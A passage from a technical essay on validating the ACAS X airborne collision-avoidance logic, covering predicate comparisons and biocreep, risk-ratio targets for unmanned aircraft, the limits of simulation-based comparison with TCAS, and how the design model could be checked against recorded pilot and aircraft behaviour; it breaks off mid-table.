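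The 510(k) condition about different questions has no close counterpart in the ICAO or railway rules, which can treat a table computed from a design model as similar to a set of handwritten rules if both do the same job under the same conditions. Under the 510(k) test, a critic could object that the table raises a question TCAS did not raise in that form, which is whether the probabilities used to compute it are right. A defender would answer that the safety question is still whether the aircraft miss each other, and that only the place where engineers would look for a fault has changed. Which of them is right depends on how much of that safety question a comparison of behaviour can settle.

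### Five generations later

A device cleared under 510(k) can become the predicate (the device used for comparison) for the next one. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, traced one hip implant back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Each clearance had needed only a comparison with a device already cleared or on sale. DePuy, the implant's maker, had recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

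The arithmetic shows how a chain can go wrong even when every assessor does the job properly. No finite test can prove two risks exactly equal, so assessors usually allow a margin. Suppose that each generation may be 5 per cent worse than the last. If every generation uses the full margin, the risk after five of them is

1.05⁵ = 1.276

times the original, an increase of about 28 per cent. After ten generations it is 63 per cent higher, and after fifteen it has more than doubled. Statisticians who design drug trials know the effect as *biocreep*.

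These figures are the maximum the rule permits. A generation that improves on its predecessor lowers the total, and collision-avoidance systems have mostly improved. Still, designers under pressure to reduce unnecessary alerts have a reason to use the margin, because alerting later often reduces safety slightly.

One remedy is to compare every generation with the original system, so that even the fifth generation may be at most 5 per cent worse than the original. The American operating rule comes close to this, since it requires equivalence to TCAS II version 7.0 or later. Read literally, the rule would still require a successor to ACAS Xa to be compared with TCAS.

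A fixed reference allows new systems to lose safety gains made by earlier generations. If the third generation halves the original risk, the fourth can return to the original level and still pass. Someone also has to maintain a working simulation of the reference, and matching it may become too easy as traffic changes. An assessor can largely address these weaknesses by requiring comparison with both the original system and the one now in service.

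The other remedy is a *superiority requirement*, under which each new system must be shown to be safer than the last. This stops drift, apart from the occasional false pass, but it also blocks useful changes. With the usual 5 per cent chance of a false pass, a system exactly as safe as its predecessor fails 19 times out of 20. EASA saw the gains from ACAS Xa as mainly operational, so a strict superiority requirement might have delayed it for lack of a demonstrated safety gain.

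### Unmanned aircraft, which have no incumbent

Unmanned aircraft have no suitable reference system. TCAS is unsuitable because many of them cannot climb fast enough to follow its advisories. A pilot looking out of the window is unsuitable because the pilot's performance varies with light, haze and workload. Developers therefore need an absolute target, usually a maximum risk ratio, for *detect-and-avoid* equipment, which takes over the pilot's job of noticing other aircraft and keeping away from them.

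In principle an engineer can derive it. Estimate how often the aircraft would collide without the equipment, decide how often they may collide, and divide:

required risk ratio = acceptable collision rate ÷ collision rate without the equipment

If controllers or other equipment also prevent some of the collisions, their effect lowers the denominator and makes the requirement easier to meet.

*NAS-wide Encounter Rate Evaluation using Historical Radar Data*, a NASA study, supplied part of the denominator. The researchers took 21 days of air-defence radar recordings from 2012 and replayed the aircraft flying under visual rules. To this traffic they added about 20,000 simulated unmanned flights a day on 18 kinds of mission, from carrying cargo to monitoring fires, a total of some 26,000 flight hours. They counted an encounter when two aircraft were within 2,000 feet vertically and were either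 within 4,000 feet horizontally or no more than about 100 seconds from being that close. The unmanned aircraft did not manoeuvre to avoid the replayed traffic.

For aircraft without transponders, the radar recordings usually gave no altitude, so the researchers assigned each one a single cruising altitude. The count therefore leaves out encounters caused by those aircraft climbing or descending, and any error in the count causes a corresponding error in the required ratio.

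The choice of acceptable rate matters even more. Katz and colleagues estimate that American general aviation, which is mostly small private aircraft, has about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours, some 160 times the rate for jets. In the table below, the NMAC rates without equipment are invented, and one NMAC in ten is counted as a collision.

| Acceptable collision rate | Required ratio if an NMAC would occur every 100,000 hours | Required ratio if an NMAC would occur every 50,000 hours |
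|---|---|---|
| As in general aviation | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| As for jets | 0.0015 | 0.0008 |

A requirement based on general aviation's rate is demanding but realistic. No single piece of equipment is likely to meet one based on the jets' rate, so most of the protection would have to come from other layers.

The figures in force seem more likely to be borrowed from TCAS. ICAO's Annex 10 requires collision-avoidance logic for manned aircraft to achieve a risk ratio of 0.18 against an unequipped intruder, 0.32 against an equipped intruder that does not respond, and 0.04 when both aircraft respond. TCAS meets the limits of 0.18 and 0.04 comfortably, since the estimates given earlier amount to ratios of 0.125 and about 0.016. These are the obvious figures to use for ACAS Xu, because its aircraft share airspace with airliners.

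The standards body ASTM International set limits for small unmanned aircraft, the class that ACAS sXu serves, in F3442, first published in 2020. The maximum is 0.18 against intruders that broadcast their position and 0.30 against those that do not. ASTM also limits how often another aircraft may come uncomfortably close, to 0.40 and 0.50 respectively of the frequency without the equipment. The 0.18 limit equals ICAO's figure, which suggests that the target came from the incumbent even though the incumbent could not serve as the reference for these aircraft.

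A risk ratio is only partly an absolute target. It compares the equipment with no equipment, so the encounter rate cancels, as it does in a comparison with TCAS. Adami, Calhoun and colleagues (2021), in *Encounter Generation, Simulation, and Analysis*, used this to test an early version of ACAS Xr. They took simulated air-taxi flights and recorded traffic from southern California and started all the trajectories at the same moment, which produced about 3.5 million encounters, far more than would occur if the flights kept their real times. The risk ratio is still usable even though collisions per flight hour can't be calculated from such traffic.

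It can vary a great deal from one set of encounters to the next. Adami and colleagues gave NMAC counts for four days of recorded traffic:

| Recorded traffic | NMACs without ACAS Xr | NMACs with ACAS Xr | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 163 | 52 | 0.32 |
| 14 January | 274 | 4 | 0.015 |
| 24 January | 196 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 4 April | 160 | 1 | 0.006 |
| All four days | 793 | 58 | 0.07 |

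Against a limit of 0.18, the system passes on the four days combined but fails on 11 January, which accounts for 52 of the 58 remaining NMACs. The analysis was unfinished, and a fault in the simulation may have caused that day's result. But an assessor who had only that day's traffic would have rejected a system that looks nearly perfect on the other three days. ICAO deals with this by specifying the encounters as well as the limits, so every developer has to meet 0.18 on the same simulated traffic.

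## What a favourable comparison shows about the model

In SESAR's simulations of European traffic, safety improved by 16 per cent when every aircraft carried ACAS Xa instead of TCAS II. This result measures the installed policy, but in the development loop that Zou and colleagues describe, such a result is also the reason for accepting the design model. This is *indirect validation*. Dynamic programming finds the best policy for whatever model it is given, apart from small errors caused by the grid, so a serious weakness in the policy should come from the model, and a strong policy suggests that the model is sound.

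Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center disagree and argue that confidence in the system requires assessing the model's quality directly. The developers themselves had warned in a 2010 Lincoln Laboratory conference paper, *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors*, that inaccuracies in the model could make the system vulnerable in service.

A pass is good evidence for a model only if poor models usually fail. Suppose that half of all candidate models are good, and that 95 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the poor ones pass. Then 95 per cent of the models that pass are good. If 60 per cent of the poor ones pass instead, the figure drops to 61 per cent. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real pass rate for poor models, and much of the disagreement is about how high it is.

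### A model that failed

Some models fail this comparison. In 2010 Kochenderfer and colleagues computed an early logic from a very simple model and ran it against TCAS in 500,000 simulated encounters. Without any system, the probability of an NMAC was 0.00311 per encounter. TCAS reduced it to 0.000172, but the computed logic only to 0.000424, more than twice as high. The computed logic alerted in 13 per cent of encounters, compared with 51 per cent for TCAS. Anyone using indirect validation would have rejected the model, or at least sent it back for revision.

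The result did not show what to fix. In one encounter, the computed logic issued an advisory to descend below a climbing intruder. The intruder then levelled off, and the aircraft came too close because the logic could not change an advisory once it was issued. This missing action was as much at fault as a wrong probability in the model. TCAS also began with a descent, but strengthened it in time.

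Kochenderfer and colleagues also expected that a lower penalty for alerting would reduce the number of NMACs. If so, lowering the penalty might have turned the failure into a pass without any improvement in the transition probabilities. The comparison tests the probabilities, the costs and the available actions together, so neither a pass nor a failure can be attributed to the probabilities alone.

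### Wrong probabilities, right actions

The York toy problem shows how a poor model can pass. A manoeuvre costs 100 and level flight earns 50, so manoeuvring is worse by 150 before collisions come into it. A collision costs 10,000. A manoeuvre is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the collision probability by more than

150 ÷ 10,000 = 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. All that matters for the action is whether the predicted reduction is above or below that threshold.

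| Predicted reduction (points) | True reduction (points) | Action chosen | Best action | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | Manoeuvre | Manoeuvre | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | Level off | Manoeuvre | 50 |
| 1 | 30 | Level off | Manoeuvre | 2,850 |

The aircraft acts correctly in the first row, even though the model is wrong by a factor of ten, but acts incorrectly in the second, where the model is wrong by only a factor of two. The third prediction is off by about as many points as the first, but its error has serious consequences.

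The table gives some support to indirect validation. Close to the threshold, a wrong choice does little harm because the two actions are almost equally good. A seriously harmful mistake requires a large error that also falls on the wrong side of the threshold, and if such errors are common, they should produce extra NMACs in simulation. The simulation will not reveal the first model's error, but that error does no harm.

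The error in the model's probabilities does no harm while the costs stay the same, but changing the costs, which express only a preference, can expose it. Suppose pilots complain about unnecessary manoeuvres, and engineers raise the penalty for manoeuvring to 500 more than the penalty for levelling off. The threshold for manoeuvring rises to 5 points, so a predicted reduction of 3 points in the probability of collision is no longer enough. The aircraft levels off, although a manoeuvre would have prevented 30 collisions in every 100 such encounters.

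A full simulation gave a similar result. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer (2011), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, computed logic tables from three models of the pilot. In the first, the pilot always responds after a fixed delay. In the other two, the delay is random. When the advisory changes, the pilot in the second model drops the old advisory at once, while the pilot in the third keeps following it until responding to the new one. The researchers then tested each table, and TCAS, with each kind of simulated pilot in half a million encounters.

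NMACs per million encounters:

| Simulated pilot | Table for fixed delay | Table for random delay, old advisory dropped | Table for random delay, old advisory kept | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 58 | 59 | 73 | 113 |
| Random delay, old advisory dropped | 140 | 72 | 79 | 269 |
| Random delay, old advisory kept | 93 | 65 | 67 | 206 |

The table computed for a fixed delay leads to about half as many NMACs as TCAS in every row of the results, so it passes the comparison whether its pilot model is right or wrong. But when simulated pilots respond at random and drop the old advisory, it leads to 142 per cent more NMACs than with the pilot it was designed for, and nearly twice as many as the table computed from the correct model.

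The ratio to TCAS hardly changes, probably because TCAS also plans for a fixed delay, and unpredictable pilots harm both systems about equally. Because these effects cancel in the ratio, the comparison hides the fault in the model.

Two of the tables score 58 and 59 with fixed-delay pilots, although they come from quite different pilot models. The standard errors average about 10 per cent of the estimates, so an assessor who tested only with fixed-delay pilots could not have told which model was better. The difference would have appeared only in tests with less predictable pilots.

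However, the computed tables beat TCAS in all nine results. A regulator deciding whether to replace TCAS would have made the right choice each time without knowing how pilots behave, but would not have learned that a better pilot model could halve the remaining risk.

### The average depends on the traffic

A comparison usually ends in an average over many encounters, and an average can hide a part of the model that is badly wrong. Suppose the incumbent leaves an NMAC risk of 0.02 in every kind of encounter. The new policy comes from a model that describes common encounters well and rare ones poorly. Its risk is 0.012 in the common ones and 0.04 in the rare ones, twice the incumbent's. If 5 per cent of encounters are of the rare kind, its average risk is

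0.95 × 0.012 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.0134,

which is 33 per cent better than the incumbent. If 40 per cent are of that kind, the average is

0.60 × 0.012 + 0.40 × 0.04 = 0.0232,

which is 16 per cent worse. The two systems are equal when the rare kind makes up about 29 per cent. Neither the policy nor the model changes between the two calculations, so a verdict on the model that changes with the traffic must be partly a verdict on the traffic.

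In *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), Stroeve of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre found a reversal of this kind between TCAS II and a development version of ACAS Xa. Stroeve generated sets of 50,000 encounters and simulated each encounter 20 times with random sensor errors. The results below are for encounters that would have ended in an NMAC without either system and in which only one crew follows its advisories.

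| Encounters | NMACs remaining with TCAS II | NMACs remaining with ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in vertical rate, no turns | 2.13% | 1.53% |
| Changes in vertical rate and turns | 3.33% | 3.98% |

If traffic consisted only of these two kinds, ACAS Xa would lose its advantage once about 48 per cent of encounters involved turns. Real traffic is different. Stroeve sampled speeds, turns and climb rates evenly from chosen ranges to see the effect of each kind of variation, and reaches no final conclusion about which system is better.

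Assessors can address the problem of averages by taking the traffic mix from radar recordings and reporting each kind of encounter separately. SESAR did both. Despite an overall gain of 16 per cent, it found that the risk ratio against unequipped intruders was about 1 per cent worse above 13,500 feet. It traced this to head-on encounters in which the intruder crossed the other aircraft's altitude while climbing or descending at more than 4,000 feet per minute. It also found twice as many very close encounters in which the system never told the pilot to change the flight path. A later European validation also found an overall gain with some weaker areas.

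So a careful comparison can find local weaknesses, but only if someone thinks of the right categories and each category has enough encounters to give a clear result. The design model could help reviewers choose the categories. In the 2011 prototype, for instance, the grid stopped at vertical rates of 2,500 feet per minute. The later tables may well go further, and SESAR does not link its finding to the grid. Still, a reviewer with the model could have looked up the grid's limit and known, before running any simulation, that intruders climbing or descending faster than that deserved a separate test.

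### When the test repeats the model's assumptions

If the design model and the simulator share a mistake, the policy will look good because it suits the simulator. A shared mistake is more likely in some parts of the simulator than in others.

The test of aircraft movements is largely independent of the design model. The encounter model has such a different structure that a policy could hardly pass just because the two models agree. SESAR also used encounter models built for European traffic.

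The independence is weaker for unmanned aircraft. Zou and colleagues point out that the radar data behind the encounter models came almost entirely from manned aircraft, and that it is unclear how well the models represent encounters between drones. A drone policy could therefore pass an evaluation on traffic that drones will rarely meet.

Pilots are harder to test independently. Validation studies mostly use ICAO's standard pilot, who responds after 5 seconds to a first advisory and after 2.5 seconds to a later one. SESAR describes a standard pilot model as one that reflects the response the system is designed for. SESAR also had a second model, which covered the wider range of responses seen in practice. Without a model like this, a comparison shows only how the policy performs when pilots respond as its designers hoped.

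Altimeter errors provide the best evidence that a shortcut used in evaluating both systems can favour one of them. Analysts usually simulate each encounter once with exact altitudes and record the vertical distance between the aircraft as they pass. They then calculate the probability that altimeter errors would have reduced that distance to less than 100 feet. This method assumes that the errors affect only the final distance and not the advisories the system issues.

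Stroeve shows that this assumption can fail. In one encounter with TCAS and only one responding crew, the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart in one run and 53 feet apart in another. Their original paths were identical, but slightly different sensor errors had led to different advisories. Compared with a simulation that included the altimeter errors from the start, the shortcut gave too few NMACs for both systems, and the shortfall was larger for ACAS Xa:

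| Encounters | Shortfall for TCAS II | Shortfall for ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Turns only | 5.3% | 38.8% |
| Changes in vertical rate only | 7.4% | 17.0% |
| Both | 5.4% | 9.4% |

In encounters where only the vertical rate changes, ACAS Xa has 19 per cent fewer NMACs than TCAS if analysts use the shortcut, but 10 per cent fewer if they simulate the errors.

Stroeve suggests a possible reason. Developers adjusted ACAS Xa over many rounds of simulation, and if they used the shortcut to score each round, they may have selected settings that do well under it. This is a guess, but the same thing happens in any field where people practise on the test. A pass after many attempts with the same method is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

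Stroeve recommends improving the test by simulating altimeter errors directly and using more varied pilots, though one could also read this problem as an argument for examining the design model. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve criticises validation studies more broadly for considering both kinds of variation only to a limited extent. Stroeve found the problem by running the policy, without examining the design model, which is a fair point in favour of comparison.

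### Errors that cancel each other out

Sometimes a system works even though one of its components is wrong, as with the overconfident tracker that SESAR accepted because the developers had tuned the threat logic to allow for it.

The York table shows how such an arrangement works, and how it can break. Take the earlier case of an intruder one column away, three rows above with probability 0.6 and two rows above with probability 0.4, where the aircraft should move down. An overconfident tracker reports probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The costs become

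level off: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 875 = 177.5

move down: 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 450 = 225

and the aircraft wrongly stays level. Engineers see too many collisions in simulation. They leave the tracker alone and halve the penalty for a manoeuvre, from 100 to 50. Moving down now costs 175, slightly less than levelling off, so the aircraft moves down as it should.

Some years later, a supplier fits an accurate tracker. When it reports 0.9 and 0.1, those are the true probabilities, and with the original penalty the aircraft should stay level. The adjusted table instead produces an advisory to descend, so the more accurate tracker causes unnecessary advisories, which in this example are only a nuisance. If the old tracker had exaggerated the uncertainty, engineers might have raised the penalty to stop unnecessary alerts, and the new tracker could then have led to missing or late ones.

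SESAR mostly tested the tracker and the threat logic separately, and the tests of the threat logic assumed perfect knowledge of the intruder's position. Its summary lists one fast-time simulation of the two together, with added noise, but that simulation used an earlier version than the final results did. The public evidence for how well the tuning makes up for the tracker's shortcomings is therefore modest.

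Engineers change the surveillance inputs to these systems. ACAS Xa can already use positions broadcast by other aircraft as well as its own radio measurements. Sagetech Avionics' *Hybrid Onboard and Ground-Based Sensor Integration of ACAS Xr DAA*, produced under a contract that ran until September 2025, covers connecting the helicopter variant to sensors on the ground. Anyone making such a change needs to know whether the table relies on accurate uncertainty estimates or on estimates that are wrong in a particular way.

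The design model can also contain errors that compensate for one another. Michael Castle, the FAA contractor quoted earlier, likened the motion model, the costs and the treatment of uncertainty to three knobs on a radio, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. If one knob is slightly wrong, turning another may restore the performance. A favourable comparison then shows that the combination works, but gives very little evidence about any single setting.

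Repeating the whole comparison after every change deals with most of this, provided the new test covers the conditions in which the old errors cancelled. But it is expensive, and after a failure engineers would again have to guess at the cause. Keeping a written record of which settings the team adjusted, and why, would cost much less and is already a small form of direct assessment.

### The case for judging only the policy

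Opponents of direct assessment start from the fact that only the policy affects what the aircraft does. A passenger is equally safe whether the model's transition probabilities are accurate or crude, as long as the aircraft does the same thing in both cases.

They can also point to TCAS, which assumes straight-line paths and a fixed pilot delay, a less realistic description of flight than the design model of ACAS X. TCAS has still prevented many collisions, and regulators accepted it because of its performance in simulation and in service. A rule requiring a realistic model would have prevented its approval.

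Realism also has a drawback, because each added variable multiplies the size of the table, so engineers have to leave things out. The fixed-delay table halved the number of NMACs even when pilots behaved differently from what its model assumed. If a reviewer had insisted on a correct pilot model first, a large improvement would have been delayed.

Direct assessment does not avoid the difficulties of a comparison either. The reviewer must decide how close is close enough, and the size of an error is a poor guide because, as the York example shows, 3 instead of 30 can be harmless when 1 instead of 2 is not. If the reviewer averages the errors over recorded traffic, common encounters will dominate the result, as they do in the average NMAC rate. The developers may also have introduced a mismatch with the recordings on purpose.

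A model can fail the comparison, as the one in 2010 did. The evidence also extends beyond simulation to flight tests of ACAS Xa, which exposed the system to real sensors, although near mid-air collisions are far too rare for the tests to confirm a risk ratio.

These arguments seem right for the decision regulators faced, which was whether to allow this table in place of TCAS. For that decision, regulators learn more from a well-run comparison than from any measure of the model's fit. A perfectly fitted model could still be combined with bad costs or a missing action, and only a test of the policy would reveal either fault.

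A favourable comparison is much weaker evidence for the next table. When Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed the method, one of its attractions was that engineers could update the models as airspace and sensors changed, and compute a new logic with relatively little effort. That works only if the numbers in the model are estimates of what they appear to describe. An engineer who updates the pilot delay has to know whether the old value was an estimate of how pilots behave or a setting that happened to give good results. The comparison used to approve the old table cannot show which it was, because the table would have passed either way.

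A pass therefore supports the claim that this version of the policy, with this tracker and these costs, is at least as safe as the incumbent with the traffic and pilots that the assessors simulated. It is also some evidence for the model, because it makes it less likely that the model has large errors on the wrong side of a threshold in the encounters that dominated the test. That evidence is stronger if people other than the developers built the encounter model, if the simulated pilots and sensors varied, and if the developers had not already tuned against the same test. It is weak for rare encounters and for errors that the incumbent shares.

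This also suggests that a direct check of the model against recordings should start with the probabilities for which a small error would change what the pilot is told to do, especially in encounters too rare to have much effect on the average. Correcting a probability that could be ten times higher without changing any advisory would be of little use.

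## Measuring the model against recorded behaviour

The NASA researchers who called for direct assessment tried it on ACAS X in 2016. They proposed *conformance metrics*, which measure how closely a model's predictions match real events, and applied them to the design model. Two of their choices are worth copying. They judged the model by how well it served for building ACAS X, and a crude description of flight may be good enough for that if it leads to the right advisories. They also tested the grid version of the model rather than the continuous equations behind it, because engineers compute the logic table from the grid version.

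An assessor could do this in four steps:

1. Choose the predictions that affect advisories.
2. Compare them with recorded encounters that nobody used to build or tune the model.
3. Score them over one second and over the whole encounter.
4. Work out where the errors change the advisory, and how much harm that does.

### Choosing predictions and recordings

For an aircraft that has received no advisory, the most important prediction is how far apart in altitude the two aircraft will be when they lose horizontal separation. The time left until then, τ, also matters, mainly because it affects unnecessary alerts. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos ran their prototype with several methods of estimating τ. When they replaced the full probability calculation with a simpler method, the number of NMACs hardly changed, from two to one, but alerts rose from 540,113 to 939,745.

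Assessors should test the model on recordings that were not used to fit it, because a model usually matches its fitting data better than new data. They should set aside whole encounters rather than scattered seconds, because consecutive seconds of one flight resemble each other. Using recordings from a different season or region would make the test harder.

Recordings contain few NMACs, partly because TCAS prevents them. Once a crew follows an advisory, the recording no longer shows what would have happened without it. The test of unadvised flight therefore has to stop at the advisory, which cuts off the most dangerous encounters just as they become informative. The rest of the recording can still be used to test the pilot model.

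### Likelihood and calibration

The *likelihood* is the probability that a model assigned to what happened. Suppose the recordings come from the less steady York intruders described earlier, which keep their row with probability 0.25 instead of the York model's 0.5. After 100 recorded moves, a model with the correct probabilities would typically give the recorded sequence a likelihood about a million times higher than the York model would. Analysts add the logarithms of the probabilities to keep the numbers manageable.

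Likelihood ranks models, but the highest-ranked one may still be poor. *Calibration* tests a model on its own. If the model gives ranges that should contain the outcome 90 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of recorded outcomes should fall inside them. With 500 independent encounters, chance alone would normally shift this proportion by no more than 2.6 percentage points. The overconfident tracker that SESAR examined failed a test of this kind because its ranges were too narrow.

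A well-calibrated model can still be useless. If it predicts the same wide range of outcomes for every intruder, whether climbing or level, 90 per cent of actual outcomes may fall inside that range, but the prediction does not help the logic choose which way to send the aircraft. Such a model gets a lower likelihood score, so an assessor needs to check both calibration and likelihood.

### One second and twenty seconds

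A model that predicts the next second perfectly can still be badly wrong about the next twenty seconds. The following example is illustrative, not taken from recordings.

The prototype's design model draws a new vertical acceleration every second, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. An acceleration in the first of 20 seconds changes the final altitude by 19.5 times its value, one in the next second by 18.5 times, and so on down to 0.5. If the accelerations are independent, the variance of the altitude after 20 seconds is

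3² × (0.5² + 1.5² + … + 19.5²) = 9 × 2,665 = 23,985,

and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 155 feet.

Now suppose that real accelerations have the same bell curve, but each has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on. An upward push tends to be followed by another, so upward and downward pushes cancel out less. The sum in brackets grows from 2,665 to about 7,204, and the standard deviation grows to about 255 feet.

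A histogram of one-second accelerations would look the same in both cases, and the model's 90 per cent range for a single second would contain 90 per cent of the recordings. Over 20 seconds, the model's 90 per cent range is 255 feet either way, but it would contain only 68 per cent of the recordings.

The error affects the predicted risk in both directions. If both aircraft fly like this and neither receives an advisory, the probability that they are within 100 feet vertically after 20 seconds is:

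| Expected vertical separation | Independent accelerations | Correlated accelerations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 feet | 35% | 22% |
| 500 feet | 3% | 9% |

A table computed from the first column would overestimate the risk from intruders at the same altitude and underestimate the risk from those expected to pass 500 feet away.

Engineers could compensate by raising the standard deviation in the design model from 3 to about 4.9, which gives the right spread after 20 seconds. The model would then fail the one-second test and predict a spread about 17 per cent too large after five seconds, but it might still produce a better table. An assessor who tested only single seconds would reject it and approve the harmful version with a standard deviation of 3.

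The more faithful remedy is to include each aircraft's last acceleration in the state, but with five possible values for each aircraft, this would make the table 25 times larger. An easier first step is to check whether the model's errors in successive seconds are correlated, which shows whether the problem exists.

### Errors from the grid

The grid version of the model has errors of its own. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos built it by replacing the bell curve of accelerations with a few sample values. As they describe it, each aircraft accelerates upwards at one standard deviation with probability 1/6, downwards at the same rate with probability 1/6, and otherwise not at all. These samples have a standard deviation of only 1.7, compared with 3 for the bell curve. To preserve the spread, the outer samples would have to be at 5.2. The mistake may be only in the description, but an assessor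 who tested only the bell curve could not tell whether it is also in the software.

Rounding to the grid has the opposite effect. An intruder climbing steadily at 1,500 feet per minute rises 25 feet each second, but the prototype's altitude steps are 100 feet apart. The method therefore gives the intruder a one-in-four chance each second of rising 100 feet, and otherwise keeps it level. After 20 seconds the average rise is correct, at 500 feet, but the standard deviation is 194 feet, when a steady climb should have none. That exceeds the 155 feet the random accelerations were supposed to produce.

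A finer grid reduces this error but takes more storage and computation. Assessors can check whether the error matters by recomputing the table with smaller steps and comparing the advisories.

### Errors that change the advisory

The York problem shows how to weight errors by their consequences. The less steady intruder differs from the model by the same amount in every state, but following the installed table does harm in only one of the four states below. The costs are for the last step before the possible collision.

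| Intruder's row | Table's action | Cost predicted by the model | Cost with real intruders | Best possible cost with real intruders | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same row | Up or down | 2,300 | 2,600 | 2,450 (level off) | 150 |
| One row above | Down | 1,600 | 1,725 | 1,725 | 0 |
| Two rows above | Down | 450 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Three rows above | Level off | 100 | 137.5 | 137.5 | 0 |

The model underestimates the cost in every row of the table. Knowing the actual risk would require correcting all four figures, but choosing advisories requires correcting only the first.

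The loss for a whole encounter depends on what happens in later steps, so the calculation has to work backwards, as the original one did. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos describe a way to do this with the policy held fixed:

Mₖ(s) = m(s, π(s)) + Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · Mₖ₋₁(s′)

Here π(s) is the action the installed policy takes in state *s*, m is whatever the assessor wants to count, such as NMACs, and T contains the test model's transition probabilities, which can differ from those used to compute the policy. The calculation took eight seconds for all 8.7 million states of the prototype. Ordinary simulation would take an estimated 17 years, even at one minute per state.

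An assessor could put transition probabilities estimated from recordings into this formula and count the design model's costs. A new optimal table computed from the same probabilities gives the lowest possible cost in each state, and the difference between the two costs is the loss caused by the design model's errors. Weighting these losses by how often each state occurs gives an average, but the unweighted losses should appear beside it so that common encounters do not hide rare ones. The result also depends on the grid and on how well the recordings cover each state.

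### How pilots respond

In the prototype's design model, pilots take an average of five seconds to respond to a first advisory. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stroeve's comparison of TCAS II and ACAS Xa, cites an analysis of 79 advisories recorded on board aircraft of four European airlines between 2002 and 2004, in which pilots also took about five seconds on average to respond to a first advisory.

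The recorded pilot delays had a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds, but those in the model have a standard deviation of about 5.5 seconds. In the model, one pilot in six reacts at once, and 13 per cent are still waiting after ten seconds. Stroeve's simulated pilot has the same average delay but a spread close to the recorded one. It never reacts in the first 2.5 seconds and takes more than ten seconds only about 1 per cent of the time.

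This difference can change advisories. With the recorded delays, an alert two seconds before a possible collision would almost always come too late to help, but the fastest pilot responses in the model can make such an alert seem worthwhile.

The design model also assumes that nearly everyone complies eventually. After 20 seconds, only about 2 per cent of its pilots have not begun. The recordings and the survey that Stroeve cites give much higher figures:

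| Evidence | What it found |
|---|---|
| 80,955 encounters near 20 large US airports, 2008–2016, excluding parallel approaches | Pilots followed 62% of first advisories to climb or descend (58% of climbs, 69% of descents) |
| 1,176 advisories in European airspace | After eight seconds, pilots had not followed 10% of first advisories, or had done the opposite; for climbs and descents, 27% |
| Survey of 3,800 pilots | Pilots did not follow an estimated 11% of advisories |

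*Development of a Collision Avoidance Validation and Evaluation Tool (CAVEAT)* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2019) gives an overall response probability of only 0.56. This figure probably comes from the same American recordings, with parallel approaches included. The figures vary partly because the sources count different advisories and define a response differently, so any figure used in the model should come with a definition.

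According to Stroeve and colleagues, compliance depends most on whether the aircraft is on a parallel approach and whether the advisory reverses its present climb or descent. The prototype uses the same response probability regardless of either factor. An average of 0.56 could hide good predictions in one situation and very poor ones in another, so an assessor should score the predictions for each situation separately.

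Whether pilots persist in ignoring advisories also matters. In the design model, a pilot who has not responded for ten seconds is as likely to start responding in the next second as one who has just heard the advisory. Real pilots who do not respond have often decided not to. The most common reason in the survey, given in 45 per cent of cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft or was already avoiding it.

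Stroeve simulated two kinds of pilot who both ignore 10 per cent of first advisories. The first kind then ignores later advisories too, while the second usually follows one. In encounters where the aircraft flew straight and would otherwise have had an NMAC, ACAS Xa left 10,300 NMACs per million encounters with the first kind and 1,440 with the second. As with the accelerations, a test of the first response alone could not distinguish the two. In the European recordings, pilots followed later advisories considerably more often than first ones, which fits the second kind better.

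A designer may reasonably compute the table for pilots who comply with advisories, then use realistic pilot models to estimate the risk. Putting the recorded compliance rate into the design model could suppress useful alerts. The prototype assigns a penalty of 0.01 to an alert and 1 to an NMAC, so, leaving aside the small reward for silence and the option of waiting, an alert is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. Suppose an advisory would reduce it by 1.5 points if the pilot followed it. With a response probability of 0.56, the expected reduction is 0.84 points, so the system would not alert, and pilots who would have complied would lose a useful warning because others ignore theirs.

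That defence does not cover the delay or strength of responses among pilots who do comply. In the airborne recordings, accelerations were mostly below the standard quarter of a g, and in the European study 31 per cent of responses were too weak to meet the advisory. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos acknowledge that their pilot models leave out variation in response strength and pilots who manoeuvre opposite to the advisory. They suggest building a more representative model from radar recordings of aircraft with TCAS.

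Radar typically updates every four seconds, too slowly to measure a five-second delay well, and the finer airborne data cover only 79 advisories. All of the recordings show how pilots respond to TCAS. ACAS Xa uses largely the same displays but changes some of the spoken instructions. For example, where TCAS tells a descending pilot to "maintain vertical speed, maintain", ACAS Xa says "descend, descend".

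### Varying the assumptions

Without good recordings, engineers can still test how wrong an assumption can be before it matters. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos computed a table that assumed accelerations with a standard deviation of 8 feet per second squared, then tested it in traffic with values from 0 to 15, running a million encounters at each setting. Performance fell when the traffic was less predictable than the table assumed, but the table still did significantly better than TCAS. They also kept the traffic at 8 and varied the table's assumption. Assuming more randomness led to more frequent alerts and fewer NMACs.

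In both tests, successive accelerations were independent, so neither could reveal the error in the altitude example. A third test used a model with a different structure, the encounter model fitted to radar recordings. The researchers also tried *robust dynamic programming*, which calculates each action's expected cost under several models and chooses the action whose worst expected cost is lowest. They used three models, with standard deviations of 4, 6 and 8.

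| Logic | Cost of an alert | NMACs per million encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | – | 11,300 | 92.9% |
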